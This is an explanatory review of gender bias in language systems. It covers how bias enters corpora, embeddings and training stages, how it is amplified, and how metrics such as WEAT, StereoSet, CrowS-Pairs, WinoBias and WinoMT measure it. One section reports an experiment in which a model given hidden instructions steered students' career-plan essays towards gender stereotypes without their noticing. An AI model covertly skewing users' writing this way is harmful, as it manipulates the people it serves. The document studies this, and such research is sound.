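# Gender bias in language systems: how it is detected, how it is removed, and why the removal often fails to carry over to whole applications

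## Gender bias in a language system and where it can enter

Gender bias in a language system is a systematic difference in how the system represents or treats people because of their gender. A language system is any software that reads or writes text, such as a translation program, a chatbot or a tool that screens CVs. These systems learn from very large collections of human writing and absorb its associations between gender and jobs, traits or family roles. The number of papers on the problem has climbed since about 2015. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 304 of them and found that most treat gender as either male or female, and that most study English or a few other well-resourced languages. Nearly all the experiments relevant to debiasing share those limits, so we can learn little from them about non-binary people.

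Debiasing is any change to the data, the model or the output made to reduce a measured bias, and there are many ways to do it. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, an early review of the methods, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) judged them "not sufficient to debias models end-to-end for many applications". Following one system through all its parts helps show why that might be so.

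A recruitment firm might use software to sort job applicants' biographies by occupation. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built such a system to study it in *Bias in Bios*. They took 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Professors were the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. Every biography opened with a sentence naming the occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence and trained a classifier, a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories, to predict the occupation from the rest. The classifier made no hiring decisions, but identifying a person's occupation is an early step in much recruiting, and mistakes there affect later steps.

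### The text and the numbers made from it

Bias can already be present in the text corpus, the body of writing from which a system learns. Sometimes the bias is in how often each gender appears. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test set. That share may be about right for surgeons with biographies on the web, but text does not generally match real-world frequencies, because people write about some situations far more often than they occur. Stańczak and Augenstein's survey lists this as reporting bias.

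The wording of men's and women's biographies also differs. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "mrs" from the biographies, then trained a second classifier to predict the person's gender, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. It was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. "Women", "husband" and "mother" were among the most predictive words.

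Software has to turn text into numbers before it can process it. A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word, and a training program sets those numbers according to the other words that occur near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vector for "surgeon" is close to the one for "physician". The vector for "surgeon" may also be biased at this stage, by being closer to "he" than to "she".

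One version of the biography sorter averaged the embeddings of all the words in a biography and predicted the occupation from the average. When the researchers removed first names and swapped the gendered words, changing nothing else, 12.2% of this version's predictions changed, compared with 5.5% for a version that only recorded which words were present. A neural network that also started from embeddings changed only 4.6% of its predictions, so the difference also depends on how the system processes the embeddings.

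De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network on biographies from which they had deleted the word "she", then tested it on biographies that still contained it. This network gave "she" much more weight than one trained with the word in place. They attributed the result to the embedding, which had been built from other text and already fixed the position of "she" relative to other words. Cleaning the data for a task does not remove bias from components that other people made.

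An embedding of this type gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. Most systems now start instead from a pretrained model, a neural network trained on a large amount of general text before anyone adapts it to a task. In pretraining, the network predicts a hidden or upcoming word, and the training program adjusts it slightly to make the actual word more probable next time. After billions of these adjustments, the model represents each word differently depending on the sentence around it, and the biggest models (large language models) write fluent text. If the corpus refers to surgeons as "he" more often than "she", the same procedure also teaches the model to give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "the surgeon said that". Researchers call the embedding or pretrained model *upstream* and the task system built on it *downstream*.

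### Adapting a model to the task

The older way to turn a pretrained model into a biography sorter is fine-tuning, which means training it further on data for the task, here biographies labeled with the correct occupation. A fine-tuned model may keep biased associations from pretraining, or it may learn them from the fine-tuning data if few of the surgeons in those biographies are women. Debiasing the pretrained model can only help with the associations that come from pretraining.

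Prompting a large language model means writing the task out as an instruction, with no further training needed. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) used prompting for the biography task, giving 16 small and mid-sized open models a biography and a list of 28 occupations, and allowing only those 28 names as answers. It measured bias as the difference between the distributions of predicted occupations for women and for men. This measure needs careful interpretation because men and women in the sample hold different jobs, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would show a gap.

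*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) used accuracy instead, on a light version of the same data. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, named the right occupation for 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men. Within single occupations, the typical gap between the sexes (the root mean square) was 28.5 percentage points. The overall gap is smaller because gaps that favour women in some occupations largely cancel those that favour men in others.

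Between pretraining and prompting, most current models go through alignment training, which teaches them which answers people want, including less biased ones. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the open model OLMo 3 through the usual stages. Its makers first fine-tuned it on about 2.1 million instructions with responses, then trained it on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, then on tasks whose answers a program can check. After each stage, the researchers asked the model for stories about workers of unstated gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the pretrained model after the three stages in turn, but carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. Alignment training can therefore shift a model towards one gender overall while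 hardly changing how it ranks jobs by gender. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) compared ten models and found that the favoured gender and the strength of the preference varied markedly.

### Prediction and the person who acts on it

An occupation classifier is biased when its error rates differ by gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured this with the true positive rate gap, the difference between groups in how often the system finds the correct label. Their simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Among 1,000 surgeons, 146 of them women, it would correctly identify about 606 men and 80 women, so women would make up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those identified. Across the 28 occupations, the true positive rate tended to be lower for whichever gender was already underrepresented.

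Deleting names and pronouns shrank these gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but the pattern remained. In a simulation where the people correctly recognised in each round became the candidates for the next, the minority gender's share shrank every round. Real hiring is not such a closed loop, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its speed.

Bias can also enter when a person makes the final decision. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed online workers eight biographies, with women and men equally represented, and asked them to pick the four that belonged to people in a given occupation, such as surgeons. They measured gender bias as women's true positive rate minus men's.

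| Advice to the workers (surgeon task) | Adviser alone | Workers with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.06 |
| Simple word-based classifier | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Random picks | −0.04 | −0.13 |

The simple classifier seems to have pushed people towards male surgeons, and they accepted its wrong answers more often than the network's (81% of the time against 65%). Peng and colleagues interpret this as bias passing to people from some models but not others. The last row makes that interpretation less certain, because workers given random picks, which have no gender bias, also ended up well short of parity. Part of the shift must therefore have some other cause.

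Working recruiters provide a better test. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies on Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a recommender proposes candidates for each vacancy and the recruiter can use the list or skip it. They divided the selection rate for women in the CV database by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.70 for the recommender's top candidates, 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list, and 0.85 for recruiters who looked at the list and then searched for themselves.

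The recruiters chose how to handle each vacancy, so the vacancies handled in each way may differ in kind. The ratio also counts everyone in the database, whether or not they suit the job, so it partly reflects the different work that men and women do. Still, the least skewed of the three processes contained a markedly skewed component, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system is as biased as its worst part.

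### Two harms and two ways of measuring

In a 2017 keynote, Kate Crawford, a researcher who co-founded the AI Now Institute, distinguished allocative harm from representational harm, a distinction the field still uses. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reported the talk. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly gives or withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a mortgage. A sorting system that hides female surgeons from a recruiter causes this kind of harm. Representational harm occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone loses a resource. An example is a chatbot that always portrays surgeons as men.

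One can lead to the other. Crawford's example was Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up ads for criminal background checks. An employer looking up an applicant might well see those ads.

Unequal accuracy is harder to classify. Sun and colleagues count it as a sign of allocation bias when a model performs better for the majority gender, while *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) treats differences in performance as representational. For the biography sorter, an error probably becomes an allocational harm once somebody acts on it. Of the 146 papers on bias that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

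Part of the reason is that intrinsic metrics are easier to compute than extrinsic ones. An intrinsic metric scores bias in a model's vectors or word probabilities, without an application. For example, comparing how close "surgeon" lies to "he" and to "she" takes little more than an embedding and some word lists. An extrinsic metric scores bias in what a system does in a task, such as the gender gap in true positive rate for surgeons. It requires a working system and test data with gender marked.

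Many papers studied bias in the embeddings themselves, which is easier than testing applications, and justified this by the effect that biased embeddings would have on applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that they knew of no earlier research confirming that debiasing an embedding reduces bias in the systems built on it.

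### What the 2019 review found wrong

Sun and colleagues had found the same gap in research on debiasing. Their main complaint was that most debiasing techniques treat a single module of a larger system, and nobody knew how the debiased modules would behave together. For example, an engineer can debias the embedding in the biography sorter and then train the classifier on the same unbalanced biographies as before. Researchers had also tested most methods on only a few applications, so it was unclear whether the methods would work on other tasks or models.

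Some methods add noise and make a system perform worse. For instance, swapping the genders throughout a training set turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth". Finally, methods built by hand may carry their makers' own biases, since somebody has to write the list of words that ought to be neutral. Crawford raised much the same worry in the keynote, asking "whose idea of neutrality is at work?"

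The review included no experiments, and two of its four points describe missing evidence more than demonstrated failure. But Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) were reaching a similar view in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*. They complained that researchers were devising fixes for separate parts of the pipeline without a common framework, and were paying more attention to symptoms than to origins.

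Sun and colleagues also sorted the remedies by whether they require retraining the model. Retraining methods change the data or the training procedure and then train the model again. They can address bias early, sometimes at its source, but they take time and computing power. Inference methods adjust the representations or outputs of an existing model, so they work even without access to the original data. Five of the seven methods in the review's table require retraining. The burden of retraining matters more today, when a few organisations train the largest models and everyone else adapts them.

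A patch is most attractive if it can serve many tasks, as a corrected embedding might, whereas a rule that constrains one classifier's predictions has to be rewritten for the next classifier. The review called for both "immediate solutions to patch current systems" and fundamental approaches to debiasing. It appeared before prompting became common, and none of the seven methods it covers was designed for prompting. Experiments can still test its concerns about single modules and narrow testing. A researcher could debias one component, build the rest of the sorter on top of it, and count the female surgeons again.

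## How training turns skewed text into skewed predictions

Bias in a language model starts as a difference in how often words occur together. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences that open with "The secretary said that", followed by "she" in 800 of them and "he" in 200. Each pretraining update is meant to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. Each "she" therefore raises the probability of "she" after that opening, and each "he" lowers it.

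If the model gives "she" a probability of p and "he" the remaining 1 − p, its average loss over these sentences is

L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, the share in the text, where it is 0.50, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.93 at p = 0.99. Training of this kind therefore pulls a model towards the skew of its text and penalises it for going further, so any skew beyond 80% needs another explanation.

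Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested whether bias in real models follows such counts. They used pairs of sentences, one fitting a stereotype about a group and the other going against it, and checked which one a model made more probable. They then measured how strongly the key words were associated in the model's training corpus, using pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would if they were independent. Models tended to favour the stereotyped sentence more strongly where the corpus did. This correlation was absent in untrained models but consistently positive from step 2,000 of training onwards in both model families tested. The pairs cover many kinds of stereotype besides gender, and a correlation cannot prove the cause, but the result is what we would expect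 if models learn stereotypes the same way they learn any other pattern of words.

### Why predictions can be more skewed than the data

Bias amplification means that a system's predictions are more skewed by gender than its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave it a simple measure. Their bias score is the share of an activity's examples that involve one gender:

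b(cooking, woman) = cooking images with a woman ÷ cooking images with a woman or a man

Amplification is this share among the system's predictions for new images minus the share in the training data. The system looked at photographs and named the activity and the person doing it. In the training set, women did the cooking in 66% of the cooking images. In the predictions they did it in 84%, so the amplification was 0.18. (The paper's abstract expresses the same result as a gap between women and men that grew from 33% to 68%.)

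Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities the average amplification was 0.050, and fewer than half showed any. The average rose to 0.072 for activities in which one gender had at least about 70% of the training images. Zhao and colleagues also proposed constraining the predictions to reduce the effect. Their task was image labelling, but the same arithmetic applies to text.

Amplification can come from the way a system turns probabilities into labels. Suppose that 80% of the secretaries in a training set are women, and that new texts about secretaries contain no other clue to gender. A well-trained model gives "female" a probability of 0.8 for each secretary. If the system always picks the more likely label, it labels all of them as women, an amplification of 0.20. If it instead picks labels at random in proportion to their probabilities, it labels about 80% as women and does not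 amplify the skew.

Always picking "female" amplifies the skew, but it is right 80% of the time, while sampling is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A developer who wants the most correct answers will choose the first rule, which mislabels all 20 men and none of the women.

Real evidence in the input reduces the effect. If half of the texts contain a pronoun that shows the person's gender, the system labels those 50 people correctly (40 women and 10 men) and labels the other 50 as women, for a total of 90 women. If nine in ten texts contain one, the total is 82. Weak evidence may not help at all. A clue that is right 70% of the time and points to a man only lowers the odds of a woman from 4:1 to 12:7, so the system still answers "female". A clue that is right 90% of the time changes the answer, and the system labels 74 people as women, slightly fewer than the true 80. Picking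 the likelier answer can therefore reduce a skew as well as increase it.

Text generators usually sample their words, often with a "temperature" setting below 1, which favours the likelier options. If "she" has a probability of 80% and the only alternative has 20%, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, so "she" comes out 94% of the time. The effect in practice may be small. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) varied the sampling settings and the type of prompt for the open model OLMo 7B, and the two together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often its texts were about women.

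Forced choices also cannot explain everything that Zhao and colleagues saw. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, used the same image task and measured skew in the model's probabilities as well as in its top picks. Average amplification was 0.097 in the top picks and 0.032 in the probabilities. If forced choices were the only cause, as in the secretary example, the probabilities would show no amplification. Correcting the probabilities reduced amplification in the top picks only to 0.067, so both the skewed probabilities and the forced choices contribute. The researchers suspected that the model had fitted its training examples too closely, which pushes probabilities towards the extremes, but they did not test this.

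Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, looked for causes in a more controlled setting. They created two artificial groups of pictures by inverting some of them, and set how strongly group correlated with the correct label. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the label. Small networks relied on the easier feature, and very large networks also amplified bias more than mid-sized ones. The same could also happen with text, since "she" is much easier to spot than the signs that somebody is a surgeon, but the experiments involved only images.

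### When the bias appears during training

In an early study of bias during training, *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) examined coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. They compared how strongly a program linked the pronoun to "doctor" in "The doctor ran because he is late" and in the same sentence with "she", then averaged the size of the difference over many occupations. Bias grew as the training loss fell, both in this program and in a small language model, and they concluded that the optimisation encourages bias.

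Some growth in bias was inevitable, because a randomly initialised model has not yet learned any stereotypes. Lu and colleagues also did not compare the bias with the skew of the training text, so their curves show that models acquire bias but not whether they amplify it. Bias need not grow steadily. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, followed a small model through its training on Wikipedia and found distinct phases in how it represented gender.

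Larger models learn most of their bias early in training. Yahia and colleagues examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In a version of OLMo 2 with a billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), the bias score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. The score changed little after that. Ten training runs of another model, each from a different random starting point, followed much the same curve, so a developer is unlikely to avoid the problem by changing the starting point.

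### What the later stages add, reduce or reverse

Thaler and colleagues could measure amplification directly because OLMo 7B's pretraining corpus is public. For each of 220 occupations, they compared women's share of the gendered words near the occupation in the corpus with women's share of the texts the model generated. In the corpus, only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. In the pretrained model's texts, women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in the corpus. After fine-tuning on instructions, it was 10.5 points higher than in the corpus, and after further training on preferred answers, it was 27.1 points higher.

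Later training reversed the overall direction of the bias, but the size of the shift varied by occupation. In the final model, women's share rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction. The average distance from an even split was 0.25 in the corpus, 0.35 in the pretrained model, 0.21 after instruction tuning and 0.25 in the final model. The final model was therefore as far from an even split on average as its corpus, but mostly in the opposite direction.

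In October 2026 Gadhia and colleagues published the most detailed stage-by-stage study, using the newer OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters. At each of four stages, they collected 2,400 short stories in which the model had to choose the gender of workers in 15 occupations, and another 2,400 in which the prompt stated the gender. A second model labelled the gender in the stories, and it was right for 90.5% of the stories with a known answer.

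When the model had to choose, tripling the odds of a woman left the ranking of jobs largely unchanged, because an odds ratio of 3.14 raises a 50% chance of a woman to 76%, but a 5% chance to only 14%. The odds varied widely between jobs. Compared with artists, the odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for secretaries and 0.006 times as high for carpenters.

The stories with a stated gender changed in other ways. The table below gives the gap, in standard deviations, between stories about women and stories about men. I calculated it by adding each stage's change to the pretrained model's gap.

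| | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After training on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content | +0.23 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Positive tone | +0.04 | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| Favourable portrayal | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.49 | +0.37 |

The pretrained model's stories about women varied more than its stories about men. Instruction tuning reversed this gap by making the stories about men much more varied while adding little variety to those about women. It also opened a gap in tone that favoured women, though the change in favourable portrayal was statistically significant only after preference training. A model can therefore write about women more often and more warmly even though its stories about them are less varied than its stories about men.

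Part of the jump at instruction tuning may come from the wording of the prompts, which differed for the pretrained model because it cannot follow instructions. It is also uncertain whether the stages after instruction tuning added anything, because the 95% confidence intervals for the odds of a woman when gender was unstated overlap heavily across the three stages after pretraining (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62). The instruction data contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a surplus to explain the shift.

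Pretrained models also start with different biases. OLMo 7B underrepresented women compared with the US workforce, whereas the pretrained OLMo 3 already overrepresented them in nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary check. Later training widened the gap with the workforce figures, except in the most male-dominated jobs. The two studies used different prompts as well as different models, and Gadhia and colleagues explicitly asked the model to fill in a gender.

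Yahia and colleagues, by contrast, found that bias stayed roughly level through the later stages. The results are compatible, because their score depends on whether a stereotyped sentence is more probable than its opposite, and adding women to every occupation can leave many of those comparisons unchanged. They concluded that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They studied models after their makers' standard training, so they can't rule out that later training aimed specifically at stereotypes could also work.

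### Whether the bias passes into people's writing

A biased model might do little harm if its users corrected its suggestions. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) had 231 students write peer reviews in German and found, somewhat reassuringly, no significant difference in gender bias between reviews written with a model's suggestions and those written without them.

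People also bring their own stereotypes to what they write. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, studied 414 people writing short stories, some of them with single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. Suggestions that went against a stereotype, such as "she" for a president, led to more anti-stereotypical stories in some scenarios, but those stories did not outnumber stereotypical ones in any scenario. Writers also overrode anti-stereotypical suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones. Even a perfectly debiased assistant could therefore leave much of the bias in the finished text.

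In *Contaminated Collaboration* (June 2026), Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues tested a deliberately biased assistant. They argued that the German study had found no transfer because its assistant had shown no measurable bias. They asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, using profiles that differed only in name and pronouns. One group wrote alone, one used Llama 3.3 with neutral instructions, and one used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers.

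The researchers scored each essay by its share of "agentic" sentences, which describe independence, goals or achievement rather than warmth and cooperation. They also counted how often the recommended job was one where the graduate's gender makes up more than 60% of US workers.

| Condition | Agentic share, essays about men | Agentic share, essays about women | Gap | Stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
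| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

The gap was 0.343 when the biased model wrote career plans by itself, so a large part of it reached the students' essays. Nearly all of the change was in essays about women, which became less agentic. Essays about men did not change significantly.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a neutral assistant may even reduce people's own stereotyping. The evidence for that is weak, since the neutral group did not differ significantly from the group without AI on either measure. The neutral group's low rate of stereotypical recommendations could also reflect a general tendency to recommend male-dominated jobs, which its students recommended to about 60% of the women and 62% of the men.

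The study shows that transfer can happen, but its instructions made the model far more biased than it was under neutral ones. Each student wrote only one essay, so the experiment does not show whether the assistant changed anyone's views or only that text. When asked afterwards, none of the 42 students who used the biased assistant said they had noticed anything unusual in its suggestions.

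## How gender bias is measured

A single biased suggestion is easy to miss, so researchers measure systematic differences across large sets of words, sentences or decisions. Two tests of the same model can give conflicting results because they measure different things.

### Distances between word vectors

The oldest intrinsic metrics work on word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, but most of their variation lay along one line, which the researchers called the gender direction, g.

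A word's projection on g is the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and g. It is 0 if the two are at right angles and 1 or −1 if they are parallel. To score a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the size of this cosine over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over the words w in N

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 0, any overlap with g counts in full, however slight. With c = 1, the score for 327 occupations in an embedding trained on Google News was 0.08. The researchers took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. Vectors pointing in random directions in the same 300-dimensional space would average about 0.046, so the score is above chance, but not hugely. Crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is provide better evidence that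 the geometry is meaningful. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions between "he" and "she".

Two neutral words can also be close together because of gender. In the same embedding "receptionist" is nearer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues measured this indirect bias as the share of the similarity between two words, w and v, that disappears without their gender components:

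β(w, v) = [w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w·v)

Here w⊥ is w minus its component along g. For "receptionist" and "softball", β is 67%. A later measure, cluster bias, does not use g. Sun and colleagues describe it as the percentage of stereotypically male or female words among a word's nearest neighbours.

The most widely used intrinsic metric is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT takes two equal-sized lists of target words, X and Y (say men's and women's names), and two lists of attribute words, A and B (say career and family words). Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

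s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over a in A − mean cos(w, b) over b in B

The test statistic is the sum of these scores over X minus their sum over Y. The effect size, d, is the mean score in X minus the mean score in Y, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

| Name | Mean similarity to career words | Mean similarity to family words | s |
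|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The test statistic is 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50. The means are 0.15 and −0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.135, so d is 1.86, close to its maximum of 2. To find the p-value, the test regroups the names in every possible way and calculates how often the statistic is at least as large as the original. Four names allow six groupings and only the original reaches 0.50, so p is 1/6, which is far from significant. A large effect size can therefore rest on very little evidence, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also cautions.

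The effect size has two other awkward properties. If every s in the table were 0.20 higher, d would still be 1.86, although all four names would be closer to career than to family. If every s were a tenth as large, d would also be 1.86. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how far apart they are, so a debiasing method could shrink all the differences tenfold without changing d.

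Using eight men's names and eight women's names, Caliskan and colleagues found that men's names were more associated with career and women's with family, with an effect size of 1.81. The human version of the test had given 0.72, but they warned against comparing the two numbers because the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people. The formula also varies between papers. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues print it with the largest similarity in place of the mean. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) recommends treating WEAT results with caution, citing a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

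### Comparing the probabilities of sentences

Pretrained models give a word a different vector in each sentence, so WEAT does not apply to them directly. One extension put the words into bare sentences such as "This is a man", but the results were inconclusive. Another approach uses the probabilities the model assigns to words instead of their vectors.

For *StereoSet* (2020), Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy had US crowdworkers write sentences with a gap and three ways to fill it. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (a stereotype), "determined" (an anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The language modelling score, lms, is the percentage of comparisons in which the model makes a meaningful option more probable than the unrelated one. The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage in which it makes the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype, and its ideal value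 is 50. A combined score runs from 0 to 100, with 100 as the ideal:

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A model that picks at random gets a perfect ss of 50, so StereoSet also reports a score that combines ss with lms. Because this score mixes fluency with bias, a fluent model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 gets 72, and so does a less fluent one with an lms of 72 and no measured bias. Researchers still use StereoSet, but not always with the same scale. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports a reversed version from 0 to 1, where lower is better and both of these models would get 0.28.

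Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, varied the group instead of the description. One of their 1,508 sentence pairs concerns a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and its twin has "male" in place of "female". They wrote the test for masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The score of a sentence S is

score(S) = Σ log P(u | all the other words in S), summed over the words u that both sentences share

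Leaving out the words that differ matters because "John" is more common than "Shaniqua" in most text, and a model could give a sentence about John a higher probability for that reason alone. Nangia and colleagues criticised StereoSet for scoring the words that differ. Their own test measures the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence scores higher. On the 262 gender pairs, the figure was 58.0% for BERT, 57.3% for RoBERTa and 64.9% for ALBERT, three widely used models of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the test detects some bias in all three models but cannot rank BERT against RoBERTa.

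Even the ideal score is in dispute. Nangia and colleagues set it at 50%. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an unbiased model as one that gives the stereotypical sentence an equal or lower likelihood, so a model that always favoured the anti-stereotypical sentence would count as unbiased.

### Reading gender from a model's internal vectors

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict gender from a model's internal vectors, leaving the model unchanged. For example, they might run biographies without names or pronouns through the model, record the vectors, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If half the people are women, guessing would give about 50% accuracy, while 90% would mean that gender is easy to predict from the vectors.

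A probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses gender information in its decisions. The accuracy should also be compared with a baseline that uses only the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of such biographies, and it was right 68.2% of the time, so a probe with the same accuracy would do no better. Some tasks also require gender information. A translator into Spanish, for example, needs to know whether a doctor is a woman.

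### Working out who "she" is

Coreference tests are the best-known extrinsic metrics. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a benchmark of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In one example, "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", "she" refers to the physician, who has the clients. This example is anti-stereotypical because women made up 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries in US labour statistics. Replacing "she" with "he" makes it pro-stereotypical without changing the answer. A system that uses the sentence's meaning gets both versions right, while one that relies on gender links "she" to the secretary and fails only the anti-stereotypical version.

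Zhao and colleagues scored each half of the test by F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's links that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct links it finds). A neural system, the best published at the time, scored 74.9 on pro-stereotypical sentences like this one and 47.7 on anti-stereotypical ones. The gap was smaller in other sentences, where grammar alone determines the answer, with scores of 88.6 and 77.3 respectively.

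The gap nearly disappeared in ordinary text. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders throughout a standard collection of documents, the same system's F1 fell from 66.4 to 65.9. They concluded that systems often don't rely on gender when they have enough other evidence. WinoBias deliberately leaves out most of that evidence, so its gaps apply to hard cases and probably overstate how often gender causes errors in normal use.

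Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently built a similar test, Winogender, and published it under the same main title. Only one person in each of its 720 sentences has an occupation, and the pronoun can be "they". They mainly measured how often changing "he" to "she" changed a system's answer, which should never happen. The answer changed in 68% of sentence pairs for a system based on hand-written rules, 28% for a statistical system and 13% for a neural one.

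Both groups also compared their results with the gender balance of each occupation, because overall averages can hide bias. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a system correctly links female pronouns to "secretary" 60% of the time and male pronouns 20% of the time, and the figures are reversed for "doctor". Its average accuracy is 40% for each gender, so comparing the averages shows no bias, even though the system is three times as accurate when the person fits the stereotype.

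### Following gender through a translation

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) combined WinoBias and Winogender into WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences to translate into languages with grammatical gender. A program finds the translation of a phrase such as "the doctor", identifies its gender from the word's form or article ("la doctora" or "el doctor"), and compares it with the gender in the English sentence. On a sample of translations, native speakers agreed with the program 87% of the time and with each other 90% of the time.

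WinoMT has three main scores. Accuracy is the percentage of people whose gender is correct in the translation, ΔG is the F1 for men minus the F1 for women, and ΔS is the F1 for pro-stereotypical roles minus the F1 for anti-stereotypical ones. In 2019, Microsoft Translator's German translations had a ΔG of 0.0 and a ΔS of 30.2. The system did equally well on men and women overall, but far worse on anti-stereotypical roles, such as female doctors and male nurses, than on pro-stereotypical ones.

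A system can also have a small ΔS and a large ΔG. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had a ΔS of 5.3 and a ΔG of 49.4. A system that translated everyone as male would have almost no stereotype gap, because it would get male nurses right as often as male doctors and get every woman wrong. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes that low accuracy can distort ΔS, and that a large negative value of either gap is as undesirable as a large positive one.

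### Error rates in classification

For systems that sort texts or people, most extrinsic metrics compare error rates. For gender g and occupation y, De-Arteaga and colleagues write the true positive rate as

TPR(g, y) = P(predicted occupation = y | gender = g, true occupation = y)

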